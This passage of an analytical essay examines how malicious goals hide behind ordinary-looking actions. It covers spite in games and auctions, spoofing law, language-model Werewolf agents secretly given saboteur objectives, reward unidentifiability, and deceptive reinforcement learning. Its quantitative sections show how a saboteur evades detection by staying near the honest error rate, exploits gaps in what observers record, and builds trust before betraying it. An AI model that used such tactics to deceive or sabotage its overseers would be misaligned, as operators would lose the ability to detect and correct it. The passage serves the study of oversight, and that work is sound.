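All three players prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and because their totals differ only in scale, they also accept the same gambles. An opponent who mistakes a spiteful player for a selfish one is therefore no worse off. A malicious player has something to hide in such a game only if they want something that the payoffs for winning and losing don't include. For example, a boxer may want to leave the opponent with a lasting injury, or a chess player may drag out a lost position to tire the opponent before the next round.

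*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) points out that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if both players care only about the difference between their payoffs, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. Two such players would have no reason to cooperate, even if cooperation would greatly increase both their payoffs.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven distinguish this change of goal from a change in how people pursue ordinary goals. Someone who believes that life is zero-sum may always use maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. They may turn down a joint venture because a partner could cheat, and may look hostile without wishing anyone harm. In some games with room for mutual gain, two maximin players even earn more each than two players in equilibrium.

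Because of the zero-sum result, training may not determine which goal a learning agent has acquired. Macé and colleagues argue that training on many zero-sum games, or selecting agents by their scores relative to others, could favour spite because harming others then directly earns reward. Developers would have trouble noticing, since selfish and spiteful agents make the same choices in every zero-sum game. The difference would appear only later, in a setting where both sides could gain. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting on absolute scores instead, but they offer no experiments and are not confident that this would work on an agent whose goals have already gone wrong.

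A shared reward also hides mild spite. If three robots all receive the same reward r, a robot that puts weight w on each teammate's reward has a total of r + 2wr, or (1 + 2w) × r. This total rises with r as long as w is above −0.5. A robot with a weight of −0.3 would stack crates as carefully as a loyal one, because the reward it loses from a failure outweighs its satisfaction at its teammates' losses. In a team of two, the weight would have to fall below −1, which is outside the range that Levine allows. The crate saboteur must therefore be either very spiteful or have little interest in the reward.

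### Games in which it shows

Selfish and spiteful players choose differently only when they can hurt another player by doing something that does not serve their own interest. A mixed-motive game does not necessarily give them that chance. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both kinds of player defect. Levine examined a market experiment in which players had little opportunity to transfer gains to one another, and found equilibria in which the weights players placed on each other's payoffs made no difference.

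In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. However, *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* explains that a losing bid may set the winner's price, which gives a spiteful bidder a reason to bid higher.

Suppose a painting is worth $60 to Nina and $100 to a rival, she expects him to bid $100, and the winner pays the other's bid. If she bids $60, he gains $40. If she bids $90, he gains only $10. She gets nothing either way, so if she is selfish and sure of his bid, she has no reason to prefer $90. If she gives his gain a weight of −0.5, she prefers to bid $90, because it raises her total from −20 to −5. The higher bid is risky, because if the painting is worth only $80 to him and he bids that, she wins it and pays $20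 more than it is worth to her. An observer can't tell from a $90 bid whether she values the painting that highly or wants to hurt the rival.

In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, selfish bidders bid less than the item is worth to them so that they profit if they win. Brandt and colleagues find that bids become "more truthful" as bidders become more spiteful. Spiteful bidders lose more by being outbid, because a rival then profits, so they bid closer to what the item is worth to them. Someone who judged bidders by how openly they revealed their valuations would therefore rate the most spiteful ones highest.

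With three or more players, an agent can have a different weight for each of the others. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) sets out this version of the formula, in which a player may be helpful to one neighbour, spiteful to a second and neutral to a third. Imagine three cafés, A, B and C, that share a fixed number of customers. The owner of A can either cut prices or start a joint loyalty card with C. The numbers are customers gained or lost:

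| A's choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut prices | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Joint card with C | +1 | −4 | +3 |

A selfish owner cuts prices. An owner who puts a weight of −1 on B and none on C gets a total of 3 from cutting prices and 5 from the card, so they choose the card. An owner who disliked B and C equally would cut prices, since the zero-sum argument would apply again, with B and C together losing what A gains. In a three-player zero-sum game, spite changes the choice only if it is stronger towards one rival than the other.

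Even then, the other owners can't tell from A's choice why A made it. If A had secretly bought a share of C, and put a weight of 1 on C and none on B, A would get 1 from cutting prices and 4 from the card. B's owner would see the same card whether A was an enemy or C's silent partner, and C's owner would see a generous collaborator in both cases.

Agents at the far end of the scale have no interest in their own payoff. In *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, Gairing (2008) studies players who share resources such as roads, which become slower as more players use them. Each player has a private type, which is malicious with a known probability and otherwise selfish. Selfish players want a short delay, while malicious players want only to delay the selfish ones as much as possible. Gairing measures the harm by comparing the worst equilibrium with and without malicious types. In some games,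 adding them lowers the average delay in the worst equilibrium. An agent with a purely malicious goal can therefore leave the others better off, which is a reason to define malice by the goal and not by the result.

### Orders placed to be cancelled

In financial markets, intention alone can separate an ordinary act from a crime. Traders on an electronic exchange cancel most of their orders to buy or sell, because prices move or a better offer turns up elsewhere. Spoofing is placing orders that the trader means to cancel, so that others see supply or demand that does not exist. The U.S. Code (2024) defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

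The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, would apply this rule. Recklessness is not enough for a violation, and a trader who cancels an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade does not break the rule. Having part of an order filled does not automatically clear the trader. The commission looks at market conditions and the trader's pattern of activity, but a single instance can break the law if the trader had the required intent. An industry group had objected that, without a requirement of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices were "objectively indistinguishable" from the forbidden ones. The commission refused to add that requirement because the statute does not contain it.

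In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of a trader who had commissioned two programs to spoof for him in 2011. In one round of copper trading, his program placed a small order to sell at slightly above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at rising prices, which made demand appear strong, and the small order sold. The program then did the reverse, placing a small order to buy, pushing the price down with offers to sell 184 contracts, buying at the lower price and cancelling the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and earned him $1.4 million.

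Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them while they were open, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court replied that a legal order is meant to go through under some condition, as with an order to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Coscia never meant his large orders to go through. The evidence of his intent came from the design of the programs and his trading record. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted something that acted "like a decoy". The programs cancelled large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as they began to fill, or once the small order had gone through. On the Chicago exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

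This is persuasive, but few deceivers leave so much evidence. Coscia wrote his intention into software and acted on it often enough to produce statistics. A trader who placed one such order by hand would break the same law, but the order by itself would look like any other.

Coscia hid his goal, and his conduct meets the test of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed for deception, because he would not have placed the large orders if the price had been certain to move anyway. But nothing in the case suggests that his goal was malicious. Other firms lost money to him, one of them $10,000 in an hour, but those losses were how he made his profit, and he had no evident reason to care whether the $1.4 million came from them or from somewhere else. His weight in the formula is therefore zero. A trader who placed huge orders purely to ruin a competitor, and was willing to have them filled,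 would be malicious but would not be spoofing under US law, because the statutory definition depends on what a trader plans to do with his orders and not on how he feels about the people on the other side. Other rules might still apply to him.

### One disloyal player in Werewolf

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) directly compares selfish and malicious goals in language-model agents, using games of Werewolf in which one player kept its role but received a different objective. The eight players were two werewolves and a village team of four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, a werewolf chose a victim, the Seer learned one player's role, and the Doctor protected one player from attack. The survivors then debated for up to eight turns, bidding for the right to speak, and voted in secret. A player who received a strict majority of votes was eliminated,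 and their role stayed hidden. The village won by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves won once they equalled the remaining villagers in number.

The player under study had one of three objectives. The benevolent objective was for its own team to win, as the role normally implies. The individualistic objective was only to stay alive, whichever team won, and the malevolent objective was for the other team to win. Fauchard and colleagues tested each objective in each of the four roles, using four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini), with 30 games per setting. They made sure that the player under study survived the first night so that it could influence the debate.

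With everyone benevolent, the village won 70.75% of games on average. One malevolent member of the village team lowered that rate significantly in all twelve combinations of model and village role. The largest drop, 57 percentage points, came with a malevolent Seer. An individualistic member lowered the rate by 13.75 points on average and 37 at most, but the drop was statistically significant on its own in only one of the twelve combinations, a Doctor played by Qwen (p = 0.008). Disloyal werewolves had less consistent effects, partly because an individualistic werewolf still needs its team to win in order to survive.

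Two of the settings show how differently selfishness can turn out. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| Player under study | Benevolent | Individualistic | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager, Qwen | 70% (52–83%) | 73% (56–86%) | 33% (19–51%) |
| Doctor, Llama | 67% (49–81%) | 40% (25–58%) | 30% (17–48%) |

The intervals are wide because each rests on 30 games. Fauchard and colleagues did not tighten their significance threshold for the number of comparisons, so the single significant result for selfishness in the village could be luck, but all twelve results for malevolence were significant, which luck could not explain. They also reused some benevolent games as the baseline for several roles, so the comparisons are not fully independent. The average loss from selfishness is more convincing than the result in any single setting, because most settings moved in the same direction.

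To find out whether the objectives were visible, the researchers collected what each agent wrote privately before speaking and what it then said publicly. They converted both kinds of text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used an algorithm to sort the private reasoning into three groups. The groups closely matched the three objectives, except that individualistic and benevolent werewolves were hard to separate. The public statements of agents with different objectives overlapped heavily, and how often an agent spoke did not reliably reveal its objective either.

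The clear separation in private is not very surprising, because the agents often began their reasoning by restating their instructions, with phrases such as "My sole objective is survival", and those words alone would help to sort them. The overlap in public shows only that the wording was similar, and a lie can be worded like a true statement. For example, a Seer who falsely accuses a villager uses much the same sentences as one who truthfully accuses a werewolf. Fauchard and colleagues did not systematically check whether statements were true, which they list as a limitation along with the small samples and the restriction to one disloyal player per game.

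Secret actions were more revealing. Malevolent players voted very differently from benevolent ones but received about as many votes against them as before, which suggests that the other players had not noticed. One malevolent Doctor planned to leave the Seer unprotected by announcing, truthfully, that it would protect itself. The werewolves could then kill the village's best source of information, and the Doctor would only seem cautious.

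Twice a day, the researchers also asked every player whether anyone was a "Rogue", meaning a player whose objective differed from the one its role implied. They explained both kinds of disloyalty and added that a werewolf acting as a werewolf did not count. For every model, role and objective, the loyal players answered "none" more than 90% of the time. This was correct only in the benevolent games. In the others, the loyal players usually failed to recognise a traitor among their supposed allies, even though they already knew that two of the eight players were lying about their side.

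### Damage without malice

The selfish Doctor did harm mainly by protecting itself. Benevolent Doctors played by Qwen protected themselves 5.7% of the time, selfish ones 38.0% and malevolent ones 17.1%. In Gemma's games the figures were 15.3%, 70.3% and 59.7%. A Doctor can protect only one player a night, so the Seer goes unguarded whenever the Doctor protects itself. Fauchard and colleagues suggest that this is why malevolence added comparatively little harm in this role. An ordinary villager has no protection to withhold, and in Qwen's games a selfish villager did no measurable harm, while a malevolent one more than halved the village's chances of winning.

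Damage alone would therefore be a poor guide to an agent's goal. In Llama's games, the village won 40% of the time with a selfish Doctor and 30% with a malevolent one, and the two intervals overlap from 25% to 48%. A team that lost with either Doctor could reasonably suspect sabotage but would often be wrong.

Malicious agents shared information about their roles more often than selfish ones, which made them look more loyal. Across all models, the share of a Seer's statements that revealed its role or reported a check was 53% for benevolent Seers, 45% for malicious ones and 37% for selfish ones. For Doctors, the shares were 44%, 42% and 34%. These figures are rough because the researchers counted stock phrases, and they do not treat the results as exact. The order makes sense, though, because a player who only wants to survive gains by keeping quiet, while one who wants to mislead the village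 needs the other players to listen. A search for players who contribute too little would therefore find selfish agents before malicious ones.

A selfish agent with a hidden goal can still deceive. The village expects its Doctor to put the team first, and a Doctor that encourages this belief while guarding only itself meets the same conditions for deception as the saboteur. But the individualistic players made the village lose more games without surviving significantly more often than benevolent players. Had they known this, they would have had no reason to keep playing selfishly, whereas a malevolent player would have counted the village's losses as a success.

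Incentives also separate selfish goals from malicious ones. Suppose a warehouse robot handles crates roughly because doing so saves it wear worth 1. Any bonus above 1 for careful work will make it stop. A second robot handles crates roughly because it puts a weight of −2 on the payoffs of two teammates, each of whom will lose 10 if the job fails. It has no other stake in the job. Their losses are worth 40 to it, so only a bonus above 40 will make it stop. An operator who mistakes the second robot for the first will offer too little, and the rough handling will continue.

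## Whether a harmful goal can be pursued through ordinary-looking actions

An operator who sees only rough handling cannot tell what a robot wants. Whether a saboteur can take advantage of this depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Agents can see what others do but not what they want.
2. The same actions often fit several goals, some of which may be harmful.
3. Honest agents make mistakes, so a certain amount of damage is normal.
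4. An agent can add a little damage without leaving the normal range.

If all four claims are true, an agent can pursue a harmful goal without giving the others good reason to suspect it. Few people would dispute that goals are invisible or that honest agents make mistakes. The claim that actions fit several goals has mathematical support. Extra damage can stay within the normal range only up to a limit, and the crate robots show roughly where that limit is.

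### Several goals behind the same actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent was pursuing from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal.

Suppose a robot is rolling down a warehouse corridor. At the end, a left turn leads to the stacking bay and a right turn leads to a fuse box, where the robot could cut the power to the whole building.

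| The robot wants to reach | Best move in the corridor | Best move at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The stacking bay | forward | left |
| The fuse box | forward | right |

An observer who has watched the robot move forward ten times has learned nothing about which of the two places is its goal, because it would have moved forward in either case.

Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), list this ambiguity alongside two others. The first is that multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change an agent's behaviour, which is a harmless ambiguity because the agent still wants the same things. The second is that if an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every behaviour is optimal for it, including the behaviour the observer saw.

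An observer can remove the ambiguity in the corridor by rearranging the building. If the fuse box is in a different corridor, the robot has to show where it is going from the start. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove more generally that an observer can recover an agent's reward, apart from a constant, by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments. Their result assumes that the agent follows a rule that balances reward against keeping its choices somewhat random. A saboteur has no reason to follow that rule, and if it notices that someone has moved the fuse box to test it, it can go to the stacking bay instead. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for how far an agent may depart from the standard versions of such rules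 before an observer draws false conclusions about its reward.

An agent's goal is harder to infer when the observer does not know how competent the agent is. A chess player who loses every game may be a bad player trying to win or an excellent one trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions. They show that any reward fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because for any reasonable account of an agent there is another of similar complexity with the opposite reward. Watching the agent in more environments may not help either. The observer has to combine observation with assumptions about the agent's competence or goals.

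Many of these opposite accounts are absurd. One would say that an honest robot wants to smash every crate but is so inept that it stacks nine out of ten correctly. People dismiss such accounts because they assume that others are reasonably good at getting what they want. But that assumption doesn't settle what a robot wants if it drops twice as many crates as its teammates. It may be a clumsy friend or a competent enemy that holds back to stay on the team, and neither account is absurd.

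### The price of disguise

A sceptic can argue that a robot that always behaves like an honest one does no more damage than an honest one, whatever its goal. To do extra damage, it has to act differently at some point, and an observer who knows how honest robots act could in principle notice.

This objection is correct. An agent cannot do extra damage and stay perfectly disguised from an observer who sees everything relevant. But a saboteur may accept an imperfect disguise, so what matters is how much damage it can do before others become suspicious.

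Suppose honest robots drop 10% of their crates and the saboteur drops 20%. A teammate initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a robot is the saboteur, or odds of 1 to 99. After each crate, the teammate uses Bayes' rule to update those odds, multiplying them by the probability of the outcome for a saboteur divided by its probability for an honest robot. A drop doubles the odds, because 0.20 / 0.10 = 2. A properly stacked crate multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89.

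Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying a long series of ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. Since the saboteur drops one crate in five, the average evidence against it per crate is

0.2 × ln(0.20 / 0.10) + 0.8 × ln(0.80 / 0.90) = 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044 nats

Raising the odds that a robot is a saboteur from 1:99 to even takes ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence, which requires observing roughly 100 crates. By then the saboteur has dropped about 20 crates, 10 more than an honest robot would have.

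A saboteur that drops only 12% of its crates leaves far less evidence:

0.12 × ln(0.12 / 0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88 / 0.90) ≈ 0.0021 nats

The saboteur's teammate now needs about 2,200 crates to reach even odds. The saboteur drops only two extra crates in every hundred, but by then that adds up to 44.

| Saboteur's drop rate | Evidence per crate | Crates until even odds | Extra crates dropped by then |
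|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.044 nats | 100 | 10 |
| 12% | 0.0021 nats | 2,200 | 44 |
| 11% | 0.00054 nats | 8,500 | 85 |

Slower sabotage does more damage before suspicion forms because the evidence shrinks faster than the harm. Close to the honest rate, the evidence per crate is roughly proportional to the square of the excess over that rate. A saboteur that goes from 12% to 11% halves the extra damage per crate but cuts the evidence per crate to about a quarter. It can therefore continue for about four times as long and do about twice as much damage in total.

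At a lower drop rate, the saboteur needs more time to do the same damage. In a job of 100 crates, it would drop 10 extra crates at the 20% rate but just two at the 12% rate. If it sets its rate so that suspicion reaches even odds only as the job ends, it can drop about 10 extra crates in a job of 100 and about 90 in a job of 10,000. The longer job allows about nine times as much damage, but the extra losses fall from a tenth of the crates to less than a hundredth. The saboteur can therefore break many crates over a long job, but not enough to make the job fail.

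These figures are averages, and results vary considerably by chance. After 100 crates, a saboteur with a 20% drop rate will usually have dropped between 16 and 24. Its teammate puts the probability of sabotage at 3% after 16 drops, 46% after 20, and 96% after 24. Even odds are also an arbitrary threshold. An operator who inspects any robot whose probability of being a saboteur reaches 10% would act after about 54 crates at the 20% rate and 1,140 at the 12% rate.

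### What the observer has to know

The calculation's assumptions favor the teammate. The teammate sees every crate, knows which robot handled it, and knows exactly how often honest robots and saboteurs drop crates. All crates are equally hard to carry, and the saboteur never changes how often it drops them. The teammate also takes sabotage seriously from the start. If its prior were zero, no number of broken crates would change its mind, since zero times any ratio is zero.

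Looking for the wrong kind of saboteur can be worse than not looking. Suppose the teammate expects saboteurs to drop 20% of their crates, but this one drops 12%. Since 12% is closer to the honest rate than to 20%, each crate counts on average as evidence of innocence. After 100 crates and 12 drops, the teammate's estimate of the probability of sabotage has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 770, and it tends to keep falling the longer the teammate watches.

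Differences between honest robots also help the saboteur. If honest robots with worn grippers drop 12% of their crates and others drop 8%, a saboteur that drops 12% behaves exactly like an honest robot with a worn gripper, and observing more crates won't distinguish them. The saboteur does no more damage than the worst honest robot, but it still does more than an average honest robot would in its place.

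The saboteur may also do damage that nobody is measuring. Suppose that ten crates in every hundred hold glass worth $100 and the rest hold goods worth $1. An honest robot that drops ten crates at random will destroy $109 of goods on average, while a saboteur that drops the ten crates of glass will destroy $1,000. A teammate who only counts drops can't distinguish the two robots, but would notice the sabotage almost immediately by also recording what was in the crates. An agent can also exploit timing by behaving well until a single failure would do more damage than all the others combined.

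The fourth premise therefore holds when honest performance varies, the job is long, or the observer records too little. It fails when the observer knows exactly how honest agents behave in every situation and can watch for long enough.

### Routes that hide a destination

Researchers have designed agents that deliberately create the ambiguity in the corridor example. *AI Deception* describes their methods, known as deceptive reinforcement learning, as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, because the agent learns to mislead anyone trying to infer its reward from its behaviour. Most of the methods were meant for privacy or defence. Typical examples are a cash van, a delivery drone that someone might attack, and troops on the move. The goals in these cases are secret but not malicious, though the same mathematics would apply to malicious goals.

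Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, begin by modeling an observer who has a prior over the agent's possible destinations and expects it to take fairly short routes. The observer considers a destination less likely the more steps the agent would have wasted if it were going there.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from its real goal and five steps from a decoy. It takes two steps toward the decoy that bring it no closer to the real goal. If it is heading for the real goal, those two steps were wasted. An observer who expects efficient movement might treat each wasted step as making a route 2.7 times less likely, and would then think there is an 88% chance that the agent is heading for the decoy. An observer who expects a lot of wandering might use a factor of only 1.1, which would make the chance 55%.

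The agent chooses its route with this observer in mind. It must reach its real goal with the highest probability possible, and among the policies that do so, it picks the one with the lowest "deception cost". To exaggerate, it uses this cost at each point along the way:

cost = 1 + probability of the real goal − probability of the likeliest decoy

The penalty is zero when the observer is certain that the agent is going to a decoy. To stay ambiguous, the agent instead adds up the differences between the probabilities of all the possible goals, so the penalty is zero when every goal is equally likely.

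If the observer expects almost random movement, the agent takes the shortest route, because no detour would mislead such an observer. The observer still can't infer the goal from that route. Similarly, if the honest robots in the warehouse were very unreliable, a saboteur would need little effort to disguise itself.

Savas and colleagues showed 320 people part of a route on a small grid with two possible goals and asked them to guess where the agent was going. The exaggerated routes led to wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest route, and they kept misleading people until about the halfway point. Going to the decoy first and then to the real goal also worked well on this map, but less well in a second study with four possible goals.

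A simulation on the streets of Manhattan shows how a deadline limits this kind of deception. When the agent had to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of at least 80%, it did not have enough time to disguise its goal and took the shortest route. With 40 minutes, it first crossed to the other side of the road network, towards the decoy.

Savas and colleagues assumed that the agent already knew how its environment worked, but other researchers then adapted the idea to agents that have to learn this by trial and error. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) starts from a 2021 method that considers only actions that make enough progress towards the real goal, and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. The method did badly when the agent had to learn from experience, because the agent practised honest routes to each possible goal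 and rarely visited the places that a deceptive route would pass through. Its routes were 1.6 times as costly as the best possible one. Lewis and Miller reduced this to 1.1 times by having the agent practise while behaving deceptively.

### Misleading an observer about rewards

A reward can describe much more than a destination. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, try to deceive an adversary who uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a whole system values. They define three kinds of deception:

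- Diversionary deception leads the adversary to any wrong conclusion.
- Targeted deception leads the adversary to a particular wrong conclusion.
- Equivocal deception makes the real goal and a decoy look equally likely.

The system normally chooses the policy with the highest total reward. For each kind of deception, Kim and colleagues add a term with a weight β, which sets how much deception matters compared with reward:

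- Diversionary: reward + β × (distance from honest behaviour)²
- Targeted: reward − β × (distance from behaviour that suggests the chosen false goal)²
- Equivocal: reward − β × (time at the real goal − time at the decoy)²

"Behaviour" here means how often the system expects to take each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less.

They also prove a limit on how much reward the system can lose. In the diversionary case, the honest policy is at zero distance from itself, so its score is simply its reward, R*. The deceptive policy must score at least as much, or the system would have chosen the honest one. If the deceptive policy earns R, then

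R + β × distance² ≥ R*

and so the loss, R* − R, is at most β × distance². Since the distance cannot exceed a fixed maximum, the worst possible loss grows in proportion to β. Similar arguments cover targeted and equivocal deception.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of five machines, of which one or two were real and the rest were decoys. At each step, a machine could wait, defend itself or reset. The adversary observed 500 runs of 500 steps each, inferred the rewards, and attacked whichever machine seemed most important. The table gives the lowest β at which they judged each kind of deception to work in two versions of the network. The attacks it reports are by an adversary that inferred rewards with a neural network.

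| Deception | β | Reward kept | Attacks on a real machine, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 99 to 100 |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 98.04% and 99.07% | 0 and 0 |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 99.95% and 99.90% | 0 and 0 |
| Equivocal | 50 | 99.99% and 99.98% | 36 and 34 |

The system kept at least 98% of its reward in every case, far more than the proof guarantees. For diversionary deception in the second version of the network, the proof allows a loss of about a third at that setting, but the actual loss was less than 1%. A higher weight did not always improve the deception. In the first version of the network, raising β to 0.9 allowed the adversary to find the real machine in 42 of 100 runs.

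Deception probably required so little sacrifice because of how the network was set up. Decoy machines earned only 1% as much as real ones, so the system could change what they did and lose almost nothing. The crate saboteur has no decoys and can mislead only through its own work. The adversary in the simulation also had no prior idea of how the system should behave and did not suspect deception. Teammates who know that honest robots drop 10% of their crates can compare the saboteur with that rate. The 98% is therefore good evidence that misleading a naive observer can require little sacrifice, but weak evidence about a saboteur working among experienced colleagues.

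In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) trained agents to be hard to predict. After each run, a simple model learned to imitate the agent from some of its moves, and the agent lost reward according to how well the model predicted other moves. In one game, a "minnow" had to get past a "shark" to the opposite wall. With a moderate penalty, the minnow learned to swim towards the shark and then curve away. It had a high success rate, and its moves were hard to predict. With too large a penalty, agents became erratic and did their tasks badly. Adding random noise to an ordinary minnow did not make it as hard to model.

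Being unpredictable is different from hiding a goal, however. The minnow's goal is always to reach the far wall, whatever path it takes. A saboteur on a team, by contrast, is safest when its teammates can predict its actions by assuming that it is honest.

### Observers that learn from experience

All these methods assume an observer who does not learn from one encounter to the next. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, tested an observer who does. Their agent travelled to one of five possible goals on a large grid, 400 times in a row. Each time, the observer saw roughly the first half of the route and guessed the goal. It then learned the full route and the true goal, and updated its model. The agent, in turn, learned the probability the observer had assigned to each goal.

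The older methods worked at first because the observer had trained on honest routes. But they used much the same deceptive route every time, and the observer learned to recognise it. An agent that adjusted its policy after each trip also fell behind the observer, because it was always responding to the observer's previous model. Cao and colleagues added a second adjustment after every two trips, which took account of how the observer's model was changing. This agent stayed deceptive through all 400 trips, though its routes were slightly longer. When simulated pirates used the observer's guesses to hunt the agents, they caught every kind of agent more often as the observer improved, but caught this one least often.

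A fixed disguise therefore becomes less effective when the observer learns the truth after each encounter. This happens with a cash van, whose destination is obvious once it arrives. In the warehouse, nobody tells the teammates which drops were deliberate, so they can collect years of records without a confirmed case of sabotage to learn from. The saboteur, in turn, isn't told how much its teammates suspect it.

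### Bayesian belief manipulation

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents to conceal their side in a hidden-role game by rewarding them for lowering other players' belief in their true role. They called the method Bayesian belief manipulation.

The game Rescue the General has three teams. In the main version, four blue players know where a general is and try to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and shoot the general before they succeed. One green player cuts wood and has no stake in the outcome. Players can see only a few squares around them and communicate only by moving and shooting. The red player can see the roles of nearby players, but blue players do not know who their teammates are.

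When red considers an action, it estimates how the action would look to another player. It compares how likely a red player would be to act that way with how likely any player would be, given what the observer currently believes:

ρ = probability of the action from a red player / probability of the action averaged over all roles

If ρ is above 1, the action makes the observer more confident that the player is red. Red receives a bonus of −log ρ, so it loses reward for these actions and gains reward for actions that make the observer less confident.

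Suppose a blue player thinks there is a 20% chance that another player is red and an 80% chance that they are blue. In the current situation, a red player would shoot half the time and a blue player 5% of the time. Shooting gives ρ = 0.50 / 0.14, or about 3.6, which raises the blue player's suspicion from 20% to 71% and reduces red's reward by 1.27. Not shooting gives ρ = 0.50 / 0.86, or about 0.58, which lowers the suspicion to 12% and increases red's reward by 0.54.

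With the bonus, red gains almost nothing by trying to fool a player who already knows its role, and it loses nothing by shooting where it believes nobody could interpret the shot as a sign of being red. A neural network learns to estimate what the other players believe, and the agent needs this network only during training.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents with the bonus, weighted to make up about a quarter of red's reward, and four without it. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.707 to each player's true role when facing red players trained without the bonus, and 0.617 when facing those trained with it. A blue player using only the number of players on each team would have scored 0.659, so the paper concludes that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But the margin of error on the 0.617 is 0.08, so blue may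 have done as well as it would have using team sizes alone.

The bonus raised red's average game score only slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21, and only towards the end of training. Red scores 10 for killing the general and −10 if blue completes the rescue, so if every game had ended in one of these two ways, red would have won about 14% of games instead of 6%. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but eventually did just as well.

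Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception helped red less than they had expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy was hard to find by trial and error. Surprisingly, green players became more deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red had learned to pass for green, so green had to avoid looking green to escape attack by blue.

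Language models have since made this kind of training unnecessary in some games. The malevolent Werewolf players that Fauchard and colleagues studied needed only a different objective in their instructions.

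## Cooperating first and exploiting trust later

A saboteur that drops an extra crate now and then leaves a little evidence each time. It could avoid this by stacking every crate as carefully as an honest robot until the operator gave it a load worth more than all the others together, and then dropping that one. German intelligence used this tactic in the Second World War. After taking control of the Red Orchestra, the Soviet Union's most important spy network, the Germans kept sending its radio reports to Moscow and included accurate and important information in the early ones. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) suggests that they wanted to keep Moscow's trust so that they could mislead it at a key moment.

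### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this problem as a game. A receiver repeatedly acts on an adviser's information without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who wants the receiver to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Some rounds matter more than others, and after each one the receiver finds out whether the advice was true. A friend always tells the truth in this model, so one lie exposes an enemy, and the receiver stops relying on its advice. Telling the truth in earlier rounds helps the receiver, which the enemy dislikes, but it lets the enemy save its lie for a round in which the lie will do more damage. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes the enemy's truthful advice as an investment in reputation and the lie as a way of exploiting that reputation.

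Suppose a target thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner is a friend. The partner cooperates in two small rounds. A friend would do that, but so would an enemy that was waiting for something bigger, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 90%. In the third, large round, trusting a friend brings the target 10 and trusting an enemy costs it 50. The target expects

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = +4

and should trust. If an enemy could cost it 100, it expects

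0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

and should refuse, even though its partner has a perfect record.

The record would be better evidence if some enemies betrayed the target in the small rounds. If an enemy cooperates in both small rounds with probability q, then after two cooperative rounds the odds that the partner is a friend are 9 to q, and the target should trust the partner as long as the possible loss is below 90/q.

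| Chance that an enemy cooperates in both small rounds | Probability of a friend afterwards | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 100 |
| 25% | 97.3% | 360 |
| 0% | 100% | any |

If the target will refuse when 100 is at risk, an enemy gains nothing by waiting and should betray in a small round. But if every enemy did that, the target could safely trust any partner with a clean record, and waiting would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, one enemy in ten betrays early, which is just enough to make the target indifferent between trusting and refusing. The target then trusts some of the time, so waiting can work even against a target that understands the tactic.

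### A small chance of a committed type

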